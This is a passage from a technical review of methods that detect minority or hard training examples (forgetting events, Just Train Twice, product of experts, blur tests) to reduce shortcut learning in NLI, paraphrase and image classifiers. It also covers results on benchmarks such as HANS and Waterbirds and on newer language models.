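The practical concern still applies, since a tracking model's answers also depend heavily on the shortcut. That dependence helps in finding minority examples, but once they are found, the record doesn't show which have an easy core feature and which have a difficult one.

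Fazla and Hashemi train two networks. When training the first, they give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which strengthens its bias. They then freeze it and train the second in combination with it, using the product-of-experts formula. An example's average loss over training in the first network is its spurious score, and its average loss in the second is its core score. They keep the examples with high spurious scores and use the core scores to choose which others to add.

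Training an ordinary network on the 10% of Waterbirds selected in this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training on all the data with the classes balanced. The paper does not compare this method with forgetting.

The test Kumar proposed in August 2026 disturbs the inputs of a fully trained network and needs no record of training. On Waterbirds, blurring the images changed the network's prediction for 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% of the two majority groups. The test flagged 462 images, which included 70.4% of the minority images, but only 36.6% of the flagged images were from the minority.

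The group rates imply that the Just Train Twice error set contained about half of the minority images, and that these made up about 46% of the set. The blur test thus seems to find more of the minority images, but with more false alarms. Rebalancing the training data with the images flagged by the blur test raised worst-group accuracy by more than Just Train Twice did, but only to 80.8%. Kumar tested only one dataset with a single seed, so the comparison is tentative. The test would also need a disturbance other than blur to work on text.

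### The signals side by side

| Signal | What it measures, and when | Extra cost | Main free settings | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting (Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues) | right or wrong answers of a small model, after each epoch | 20 to 30 minutes for MNLI | tracking model, number of epochs | second round on the forgettable set |
| Final loss (Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues) | loss at the end of training | one training run | model, number of epochs, cutoff | second round on the highest losses |
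| Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues) | errors of a model stopped early | part of a training run | stopping time, number of repeats | new model trained with the errors repeated |
| Learning from Failure (Nam and colleagues) | loss of a biased partner relative to the main network, at every step | a second network throughout | strength of the bias (*q*) | weights for the main network |
| Self-debiasing (Utama and colleagues) | confidence of a model trained on 500 to 2,000 examples, on unseen data | a very short run and one pass over the data | sample size, epochs, annealing | reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularization |
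| Weak learner (Sanh and colleagues) | confidence of a 4-million-parameter model, after training | one run of the small model | size of the weak model, mix of losses | product of experts |
| Dataset cartography (Swayamdipta and colleagues) | mean and spread of confidence, over all epochs | a full run of a large model | share of data to keep | training on the selected part only |
| Class centers (Li and colleagues) | distance to the center of each class, after training | seconds | settings of the rescaling | adjusted vectors and a new last layer |
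| Two scores (Fazla and Hashemi) | average loss in a biased and a core network, over all epochs | two training runs | share of data to keep, epochs, grouping | training on the selected part only |
| Blur test (Kumar) | changed answers under blur, after training | a full run and two passes over the data | type and strength of disturbance | retraining with balanced groups |

The weak models used on MNLI are more alike than the signals. They are weak because of a simple design, a small network, little data or little training time, but their accuracy is similar. The bag-of-words model, the bi-LSTM, the small BERT of Sanh and colleagues and the bias models of Utama and colleagues all scored between 61% and 70%. The size of the Just Train Twice error set implies that its first model got about 70% of the training pairs right.

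Using BERT itself as the tracking model, at 84.5% accuracy, gave a smaller gain on HANS. Having a model that is wrong about a third of the time may therefore matter more than choosing the best way to record its mistakes. Changing the signal while keeping the same weak model and second round would test this.

### Head-to-head tests that include forgetting

Liu and colleagues list the 2019 forgetting preprint among the work closest to theirs, but Learning from Failure is the only one of those closest methods that they tested. The direct comparisons with forgetting are in other papers, and each uses forgetting somewhat differently from Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues or tests it on other data.

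In the replication by Rajaee and colleagues, which is the closest to the original setup, the better signal depended on the test set. Forgettable examples did better than a product of experts with a very small bias model on HANS, which targets a single known pattern, but much worse on WANLI.

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on only a third of WinoGrande, chosen in different ways. The most forgotten third gave 75.5% accuracy on WinoGrande, above the 73.3% from a random third. On an older set of similar questions, it gave 84.8%, slightly below the random third's 85.6%. The most ambiguous third did better than either on both tests, at 78.7% and 87.6%. The third that the model answered correctly in the fewest epochs also beat the most forgotten third on both, at 78.2% and 86.3%.

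The 0.8-point deficit against random data could be due to chance, since each figure is an average over only three seeds. The ambiguous examples have a much clearer lead. But this test leaves out the first round of training on all the data, which the forgetting method needs, so it shows only that forgetting is a poor way to choose a training set from scratch.

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how well different scores pick out minority examples. A coreset is a small part of the training data that should work about as well as the whole. For each score, the paper ranks the training examples and calculates the average precision, which is high when minority examples come near the top. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the minority's share of the data.

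Forgetting scored 23.9% on Waterbirds, where a random ranking scored 4.7%. On a set of car photographs with misleading objects next to the cars, it scored 13.8% against 5.0%. On MetaShift, where the background is misleading, it scored only 35.9% against 30.4%. Two other signals, the uncertainty of the model's prediction and EL2N (the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer), scored well above random on all five datasets in the comparison.

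EL2N's lead is a little surprising, because Paul and colleagues found that EL2N and forgetting ranked CIFAR-10 images more similarly than any other pair of scores they compared. The way Dharmasiri and colleagues measured forgetting may have hurt its results. Their score counts forgetting events, so never-learned examples get a zero, like the easiest ones. They also tracked large pretrained networks, which may forget little. Forgetting could do better if it were tracked in a small model and never-learned examples were ranked at the top.

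Scores based on distances between vectors did worst. The distance to the center of an example's own class scored 5.2% on the car photographs and 37.3% on CivilComments, where random rankings scored 5.0% and 38.2%. Fine-tuning the network beforehand raised the distance scores to 6.8% and 45.8%. Li and colleagues use a different measure that also includes the distance to other classes, but these results still raise some doubt about whether their large gain on CivilComments comes from finding the minority.

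A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a good training set. In Fazla and Hashemi's experiments, training on the 10% of Waterbirds images with the highest EL2N scores gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1%, compared with 62.2% for a random 10%. But on another version of the car photographs, with misleading backgrounds, the same selection rule gave 28.5%, compared with 51.1% for random images.

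## Can it be done with no knowledge of the bias at all?

Forgetting and similar signals produce a list of examples without anyone naming a bias. But someone still has to choose the tracking model, decide how long and how strongly to train in the second round, and pick the tests that measure success. Knowledge of the bias can influence any of these choices.

### The tracking model limits which shortcuts can show up

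Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tried their entailment models on three more tests and found no improvement with the bag-of-words set. The first, the NLI stress tests, alters MNLI pairs in controlled ways, such as adding a true but irrelevant clause. The second, Adversarial NLI, contains pairs people wrote to fool strong models. The third, MNLI-hard, is the part of MNLI's test data that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis.

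They did improve accuracy on MNLI-hard with a different tracking model, a bi-LSTM that reads only the hypothesis. A second round of training on this model's forgettable pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 76.5% to 78.0%, averaged over five seeds. But they chose this tracking model because they already knew that some of MNLI's labels can be predicted from the wording of the hypothesis alone.

The bag-of-words model also receives the hypothesis, so it could have learned the same cues, but it can combine them with others. Suppose the wording of a hypothesis lowers the log-odds of the correct label by 1, while the overlap with the premise raises them by 2. The bag-of-words model is at +1 and gets the pair right, so the pair stays out of its forgettable set. A model that sees only the hypothesis is at −1 and gets it wrong. A strong shortcut can therefore hide the exceptions to a weaker one. Yaghoobzadeh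 and colleagues similarly suggest that simple models capture the most informative patterns, such as overlap, and that less informative ones need a model designed for them.

A tracking model also can't expose a shortcut that its inputs don't contain. Sentence length is a known cue in entailment data, but the mean of a sentence's word vectors doesn't record the number of words. For a model that uses this mean, exceptions to a length rule would be no harder than other pairs. But a model that can learn the real task will get many exceptions right. The tracking model has to be able to learn the shortcut but not much more, and which models qualify depends on the shortcut.

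A partial solution is to use several tracking models, each given a different part of the input. Leaving out the premise or the hypothesis only requires knowing that the task has two inputs. For MNLI, each extra model would take at most half an hour. However, merging the models' sets of forgotten examples would also combine the mislabeled pairs and the pairs that are merely hard.

### What happens when average accuracy decides the settings

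Just Train Twice, which repeats the training examples that a model stopped early gets wrong, needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose its settings. They also measured results without group labels, by choosing the settings with the best average accuracy on the validation set. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test set. CVaR DRO is a method that focuses at each step on the examples with the highest loss.

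| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

When tuned for the average, all three methods did worse than ordinary training, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. The comparison is a little unfair because Liu and colleagues had tuned the ordinary models for the worst group.

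Tuning for average accuracy typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights, which both make it easier for a model to memorize the exceptions. More generally, these methods usually give up some average accuracy to improve the worst group, so choosing by average accuracy favors settings where the methods have the least effect.

The same problem affects forgetting on two of its three tasks. The second round lowered accuracy on MNLI and QQP, so anyone choosing by average accuracy would skip it on those tasks and keep it only on FEVER, where accuracy rose.

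Besides the tracking model, the main settings to choose are the number of tracking epochs (five), the number of second-round epochs (three) and the second-round learning rate. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues list these values but don't explain how they chose them. They used the same numbers of epochs on all three tasks and the same learning rates on MNLI and QQP, which suggests they didn't tune heavily for each challenge set. But they object to selecting examples by loss because finding the best cutoff would require the challenge set, and the same objection applies to their learning rate.

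The falls in the table are probably larger than they would be for forgetting. Liu and colleagues report them only for image datasets, although they also trained models on MNLI and CivilComments. Just Train Twice trains a new model from scratch on altered data, while the second round of forgetting makes small changes to a model that already works. Someone who skipped the second round because of average accuracy would lose its whole gain on the challenge sets but would still have an ordinary BERT.

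### How many labeled examples are enough?

One reply is that labeling the groups in a small validation set takes little work. When Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth, or 119 images, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% accuracy on the worst group. With half as many images, accuracy fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 images were enough.

But 119 images help a lot on Waterbirds because its validation set shows each type of bird equally often over land and water. About 13 of the 119 should be waterbirds on land. If the validation set had the same mix as the training data, there would be only one or two. Someone had to know about the backgrounds to build such a set. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner must be aware of the spurious correlation and define the groups accordingly.

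Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens when the validation set has the same bias as the training data. Most of their image datasets had 800 training images, with eight in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with two in each minority group. Before any correction, one network scored 97.5% on its validation set but 51.1% on a test set with groups of equal size, where guessing would score 50%.

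They then applied several correction methods and chose the settings with the best validation accuracy averaged over the groups. This often picked poor models, especially for methods with many settings. A group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that gets half of all minority images right has a 25% chance of getting both right. Among 20 such models with independent errors, at least one would almost certainly score 100% on that group. Methods with few settings were less affected, which favors forgetting, although the study didn't include it.

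Delzer and Bender also tried to create group labels automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. They got usable labels for only five of their nine datasets, and only after a lot of manual inspection. In photographs where the intended bias was gender, the clusters followed background color instead. The experiment failed in that case, but the result suggests that such a tool can find patterns nobody was looking for.

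The most successful method in the study needs no group labels. It alters each image until the network's answer changes, and a teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. This gave the best group-average accuracy on six of the nine datasets. In the experiments, however, the teacher was a network trained on data without the bias, standing in for a human expert, so it supplied the knowledge that usually comes from group labels.

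Other recent results also suggest that relying on a few labeled examples is risky. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports that tuning for the worst group works well with plenty of data, but is so noisy with little data that tuning for overall loss is often safer. In experiments with many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that tuning for the average of the three worst groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than tuning for the single worst one.

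### Choosing a model without group labels

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, including MNLI, and trained over 10,000 models. They found that choosing among models by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one label, was surprisingly effective. This method needs only the ordinary labels.

For forgetting, selecting by worst-class accuracy would probably give the wrong answer. On QQP, the second round with the bag-of-words set lowered BERT's accuracy on paraphrases from 90.0% to 87.3% and raised it on non-paraphrases from 92.2% to 92.6%. Because accuracy on the worst class fell, the rule would reject a change that added 14 points on PAWS-QQP. On MNLI, with neutral and contradiction combined, the lower of the two accuracies fell from 84.0% to 80.2%. Worst-class accuracy can detect a bias that hurts one label overall, but word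 overlap helps with most entailments and paraphrases in the ordinary data.

An algorithm can also propose the groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) chooses the settings that maximize the lowest accuracy among groups it infers itself. This removes the need for group labels, but a group that the algorithm fails to find can't affect the score.

Jo and colleagues also tested POTER, their method for mislabeled data, without any group labels. They used the whole Waterbirds validation set as the reference and chose settings by average accuracy. They report that this can work well when the validation data represents the test data. This holds on Waterbirds, where the validation set's balanced backgrounds keep the majority from dominating the average.

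Kumar's blur test uses no group labels at any stage, but its blur is wide enough to destroy fine detail while keeping coarse shapes and colors, which suits a dataset whose shortcut is the background. Finding a shortcut in fine texture might require a different disturbance, and the method provides no way to choose one.

Even methods designed to avoid group labels usually rely on them to choose the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every model in its comparison by worst-group accuracy. That makes the comparison fair, but the scores don't show what someone without group labels would get. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), every method improved as more group labels became available for tuning.

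### The opposite bias at low overlap

All HANS pairs have complete word overlap, so HANS can't reveal a bias among pairs with few shared words. To look for one, Rajaee and colleagues trained models on MNLI and tested them on all of SNLI, with pairs grouped by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Overlap | BERT, entailments | BERT, non-entailments | RoBERTa, entailments | RoBERTa, non-entailments |
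|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The well-known bias towards entailment is extreme but largely confined to complete overlap, while the bias towards non-entailment is milder and covers a much wider range of overlap. Some of the gap may be because the examples are really harder. To see that "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", a model has to know that a couple are people and that grass is usually outdoors.

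Forgetting, longer training and a product of experts all failed to fix the reverse bias. All three improved results on non-entailments with complete word overlap, but on entailments with low overlap they did about as well as ordinary training, or worse. Yet the forgettable set did include the relevant examples, since low-overlap entailments make up a larger share of it than of MNLI.

One likely reason is that the two biases need opposite corrections. A model that answers "entailment" less often improves on HANS but gets more low-overlap entailments wrong. The forgettable set contained more than three times as many high-overlap non-entailments as low-overlap entailments, so more examples supported the first correction. The second round made BERT slightly worse at low-overlap entailments on MNLI's own test pairs, too.

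This is the clearest case of a bias that the method missed because nobody was testing for it. Researchers had studied word overlap in entailment for years, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues had defined low-overlap entailments as minority examples. But their challenge set covered only one end of the overlap range, so a method could appear to work even if it made performance slightly worse at the other end.

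### When the minority examples themselves change

Even a perfect list of minority examples covers only the exceptions in the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests what happens when the exceptions at test time are of a different kind. The smallest group in CelebA is blond men. In the modified version, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses, and all of those in the test set do.

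Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8% for group distributionally robust optimization, and from 91.0% to 56.3% for PDE, a method that starts from a balanced set and gradually adds data. Both methods use correct group labels for training. The paper's own method, which is also designed to handle small shifts within each group, fell from 90.4% to 72.1%. Average accuracy for group distributionally robust optimization barely changed (92.6% to 92.4%), so it did not reveal the drop on the worst group.

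The size of the drop depends on how the training and test data differ. One version of Waterbirds had waterfowl on land in training and seabirds on land in the test. Group distributionally robust optimization scored 91.7% on it, compared with 94.1% on the original data with some wrong labels corrected. Blond men with glasses may also be harder to classify for other reasons, which would explain part of the drop on CelebA.

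These shifted tests include only image methods that receive group labels, but forgetting depends on the exceptions it finds in the same way. In entailment, the shift already exists because many HANS pairs depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, and even finding every exception in MNLI would not change that.

### What to check when there is no challenge set

Training weak models on parts of the input is a first check that takes little compute. If a model given only the hypothesis, or only a bag of words, does much better than always giving the same answer, the data contains patterns that a stronger model could wrongly rely on.

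The forgettable set can then help identify those patterns. In FEVER, for example, 16.4% of refuted claims contain a negation word, compared with 1.2% of other claims. In the bag-of-words set, the shares are 1.6% and 3.1%. The same reversal occurs in MNLI. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues chose these words in advance, but a program could make the same comparison for every word in the vocabulary, and for features such as length and overlap. If a feature's link to the label weakens or reverses in the forgettable set, the tracking model probably relied on that feature.

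A person still has to decide whether that reliance is a mistake. "Not" often signals a contradiction, and a classifier that ignored it would be worse. The training data can show that a feature predicts the label, but whether the classifier should rely on that feature depends on what the classifier is for.

Ordinary test data can reveal some side effects of the second round. Splitting it by label and by level of each suspicious feature would have shown the loss of accuracy on low-overlap entailments. Comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after the round shows whether it has simply shifted towards one label. Running the second round on the same number of random examples instead shows how much of any change comes from extra training alone. It is safer to fix the number of epochs, the learning rate and the largest acceptable loss of ordinary accuracy beforehand than to choose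 whichever settings give the best average.

Once a pattern looks suspicious, a person can write a small test for it. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiments, ordinary BERT got 98.5% of HANS entailments right but only 29.3% of non-entailments. Testing 20 pairs of each kind would make that 69-point gap obvious, since the standard error on the lower figure would be about 10 points. Measuring a few points of improvement would take hundreds of pairs or more.

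## Does the method matter for larger and newer models?

Most of the evidence on forgettable examples comes from BERT-base. In 2021, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also tried the second round on BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters, and on two sizes of XLNet, another pretrained language model of that period. They used the bag-of-words model's forgettable set each time.

On HANS, XLNet-large went from 76.1% to 83.1%, and its best run reached 86.8%. BERT-large scored 70.6% before any second round, about what BERT-base reached only after one. The paper shows BERT-large's later HANS score only in a plot, but it gives figures for the other two tasks:

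| Main model | PAWS-QQP before | PAWS-QQP after | Change on QQP | FEVER-Symmetric (first version) before | FEVER-Symmetric after | Change on FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 36.0 | 54.4 | −2.9 | 59.7 | 67.8 | −0.4 |
| XLNet-base | 37.1 | 55.2 | −2.7 | 63.9 | 67.8 | +1.1 |
| XLNet-large | 48.4 | 65.2 | −1.4 | 68.8 | 75.3 | +0.5 |

All three models gained more than BERT-base on both challenge sets, so the gains did not shrink with size. But XLNet-large's 65.2% on PAWS-QQP is still below the 72% it would get by always answering "not a paraphrase", so a shift towards that answer could again explain much of the gain.

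A larger model can also do well on HANS without a second round. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned several models for up to 20 epochs, and RoBERTa-large reached 77.1% on HANS, well above BERT-base with forgettable examples. On PAWS-QQP, however, it scored only 39.5%, while a BERT-base that started from random weights scored 40.6%, so neither size nor pretraining helped much there. In 2020, a bigger model could have replaced the forgetting method for HANS, but not for PAWS-QQP.

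Longer training seems to have helped BERT-large only slightly. It scored 71.4% on HANS in the long runs and 70.6% in the three-epoch runs of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, although the learning rates also differed.

### The same shortcut in newer models

Researchers still use HANS to test language models, both with prompting alone and after fine-tuning. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, prompted GPT-4o to do the task without any training. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two mid-sized models on a small part of MNLI. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned larger models on only 128 pairs.

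*UNMASK* (2026) repeats ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-base, a small model. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026) uses distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

| Model | Training for the task | MNLI | HANS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none (prompt only) | 91 | 82 | Min and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | small part of MNLI | 92.8 | 72.2 | Gao and colleagues |
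| Llama 3.1 8B | small part of MNLI | 92.0 | 69.6 | Gao and colleagues |
| OLMo2 32B | 128 pairs | 87.4 | 61.5 | Boglioni and colleagues |
| OPT 30B | 128 pairs | 89.0 | 59.3 | Boglioni and colleagues |
| BERT-base | ordinary fine-tuning | 84.6 | 52.4 | *UNMASK* |
| DeBERTa-v3-xsmall (71 million parameters) | distillation | 82.0 | 52.3 | Kannangara and Dutta |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | distillation | 81.9 | 51.7 | Kannangara and Dutta |

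The MNLI scores are not all comparable, because Boglioni and colleagues used two labels instead of three. On HANS, the small models are close to chance, and the larger fine-tuned ones still label most non-entailments as entailments. Llama 3.1 8B got 99.9% of entailments right but only 39.2% of non-entailments, and Qwen 2.5 7B got 99.2% and 45.1%. Both had lower overall HANS scores than RoBERTa-large had in 2020, although RoBERTa-large was trained on all of MNLI.

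Part of the problem may again be the decision threshold. The same rough bell-curve estimate as before gives Qwen 2.5 7B a *d′* of about 2.3, similar to ordinary RoBERTa-base (2.1). With the best threshold, Qwen would score about 87% on HANS instead of 72%.

Small training sets also contain few exceptions. Even by the count of 727 fully overlapping non-entailments in MNLI, about four in five random samples of 128 pairs would contain none, so tracking forgetting could not identify any.

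Training data written by models could make exceptions even rarer. For *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to write new pairs in the style of MNLI. Of the new pairs with complete overlap, 8% were non-entailments, compared with 10% in MNLI. Further training on the new pairs did not consistently lower HANS accuracy. But when they selected pairs so that every entailment had complete overlap and no other pair did, accuracy on the corresponding HANS non-entailments fell towards zero.

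GPT-4o did much better than the fine-tuned models and scored about the same on HANS as XLNet-large did after its second round. When Min and colleagues added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, the HANS score rose to 87% but the MNLI score fell to 75%, because GPT-4o answered "non-entailment" more often.

HANS has been public since 2019, so GPT-4o's training data may include it. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have published HANS scores for the strongest models of late 2026. I expect them to do better, but the results above don't show how much of the problem remains.

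There is less evidence for the other two tasks. Boglioni and colleagues tested their MNLI-trained models on PAWS as an entailment task, where guessing scores 50%. OLMo2 32B scored 66.9% and OPT 30B scored 48.6%. The researchers also found that, after accounting for in-distribution accuracy, performance on one challenge set did not reliably predict performance on another.

There seem to be no large-model results on FEVER-Symmetric. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It asked Llama 3.1 to judge claims from its own knowledge, and the model gave a verdict on about half of them. Knowledge from pretraining could also lead a model to ignore the evidence, but this is a different cause from the one in FEVER classifiers, which learned cues from the wording of the training claims.

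Newer tests cover a wider range of shortcuts. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) introduced Shortcut Suite, which combines 3,000 examples of each kind of HANS pair with tests of other patterns, such as Biblical style. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that models can also pick up the overlap shortcut from examples in the prompt.

Gao and colleagues built a medical dataset called Diagnostic Anchoring. A model chooses among five diagnoses for an invented patient, and some cases include an early suggestion that adds no clinical evidence. The suggestion is right in 70% of the training cases that have one, but always misleading in the test cases. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.8% without the suggestion and 37.0% with it. The training cases with a wrong suggestion are minority examples, so the dataset would be good for testing whether forgetting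 can find them in a modern model.

Their own remedy needs someone to describe the shortcut. It trains the model to predict the correct answer when the prompt states the right principle, and discourages that answer when the prompt states the misleading principle. This raised accuracy with the misleading suggestion to 45.2%. On HANS non-entailments, a version that targets the word-overlap shortcut raised Llama's accuracy from 39.2% to 47.5%.

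### Where people still fine-tune small classifiers

Small classifiers remain useful where memory or computing power is limited, which is why Kannangara and Dutta study distillation. They can also be more accurate than a prompted model on a task with plenty of training data. *SciClaims* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base did better on FEVER than the paper's own system, which used a language model without task-specific training. The gap was much smaller for scientific and climate claims. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) uses small classifiers for Russian text.

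The forgetting method could be used almost unchanged in these settings, but competing methods now use language models to prepare the data. Kannangara and Dutta had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase each training example in several styles, then gave more weight to examples on which the larger model's predictions stayed the same. DeBERTa's HANS score rose from 52.3% to 61.5%, but the paraphrases alone raised it to 61.0%, so the weighting contributed little on this test.

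UNMASK searches for shortcuts automatically, checks them statistically and passes them to a product of experts. For BERT-base, this raised HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8% and lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.9 points. The 11.4-point gain on HANS is larger than the 7.6 points from forgetting, but it started from a much lower score and had a spread of 4.1. One advantage over forgetting is that UNMASK describes each shortcut, so a person can judge it.

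### What changes for generative models

Generative models often make few passes over their data, which leaves few chances to check each example. In *DAiSy* (2026), a language model with 720 million parameters trained on instructions for five epochs, but its loss on instruction data was lowest after two or three. Three checks allow at most one forgetting event. With one check, the forgettable set is the examples the model got wrong.

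One way around this is to check all the examples several times during a single pass, although each full check takes roughly a third as much computation as an epoch of training. Another is to track a separate small model, which can train for five epochs however briefly the main model trains. It would have to be a small language model, because a bag-of-words classifier can't write an answer.

Generated answers are also harder to mark as right or wrong, although a program can often check the final answer to a mathematics question. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares answers across eight saved versions of each model and defines "forget" and "improve" events in the same way as forgetting and learning events. Models often switched between right and wrong answers to the same question. However, these were test questions, so the results don't show which training examples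 were exceptions.

Two good summaries of an article, by contrast, may have few words in common. A researcher could track the loss on a reference answer instead, but would then have to choose a cutoff for counting an example as forgotten. Kannangara and Dutta had a related problem when they compared a generative model's outputs, because differences in wording added noise even when the meaning was the same.

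A single answer can also contain both useful and harmful parts. *Forgetting* (2025) describes a training method designed to make a model unlearn low-quality text. With Llama 3.2 3B, the average score was 52.2% when the method selected individual tokens (words or pieces of words) to unlearn and 48.3% when it selected whole sequences. A record of forgetting for generated text might therefore need to track tokens instead of whole examples.

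Pretraining is even harder to track. The model predicts every next token in a huge body of text, so examples have no single label and form no obvious majority or minority. Outside researchers often can't get the data. But some shortcuts may come from pretraining. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) tries to remove correlations that Qwen2.5-3B learned in pretraining. A record of the fine-tuning examples would not show which pretraining texts taught the model those correlations or which contradicted them.

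### Recent work that tracks individual examples

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to track individual examples during language-model fine-tuning to find minority examples. The closest is *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), which compares a model's learning curve for each SNLI pair with how much human annotators disagreed about the pair's label. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added weights. The link between learning curves and disagreement was stronger and more consistent in two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, than in DeBERTa.

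That supports the concern that a forgettable set would contain many ambiguous pairs for newer models too. But annotator disagreement is only loosely related to how hard a pair is to learn. Only 33% of the disputed pairs were in the hard-to-learn region of dataset cartography, and 24% of the undisputed pairs were in the easy-to-learn region.

Other researchers use such records for different purposes. *SOI Matters* (2025) sorts training examples by these records and follows how the examples change category when a model learns several tasks together. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) compares model-written data with human data. The Russian study uses the records to look for wrong labels, but the flagged examples have not yet been checked by hand.

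*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) comes closer to tracking forgetting. It follows email addresses that language models memorize during training. The models forgot addresses throughout training and sometimes reproduced them again later. The paper suggests that chance may play a larger role than previously thought in which addresses models memorize. If so, a forgetting record from a single training run of a language model could be quite noisy.

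### Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem

Most recent papers on forgetting in language models study catastrophic forgetting, where new training damages earlier abilities. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a small Llama model a hardware design language, and its scores on general knowledge and science fell. Example forgetting, by contrast, happens while the example is still part of the training data.

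Example forgetting can look the same, when measured, as forgetting caused by training on other data. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) count a fact as forgotten when the correct answer no longer scores above the alternatives, but they measure this while the model trains on other facts. Such a loss may be temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that recall of old facts can collapse and then recover while the model trains only on new ones.

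Catastrophic forgetting still matters for the second round of training, which leaves out most of the original data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) measures this forgetting in a similar setup, with the pretrained model ELECTRA. Further training only on entailment pairs without the known shortcuts lowered accuracy on the original test from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in a different sample of the original data in each epoch kept accuracy at 88.4% without changing consistency on the test of shortcut use. Mixing in original data this way might also reduce the forgetting method's losses on MNLI and QQP.
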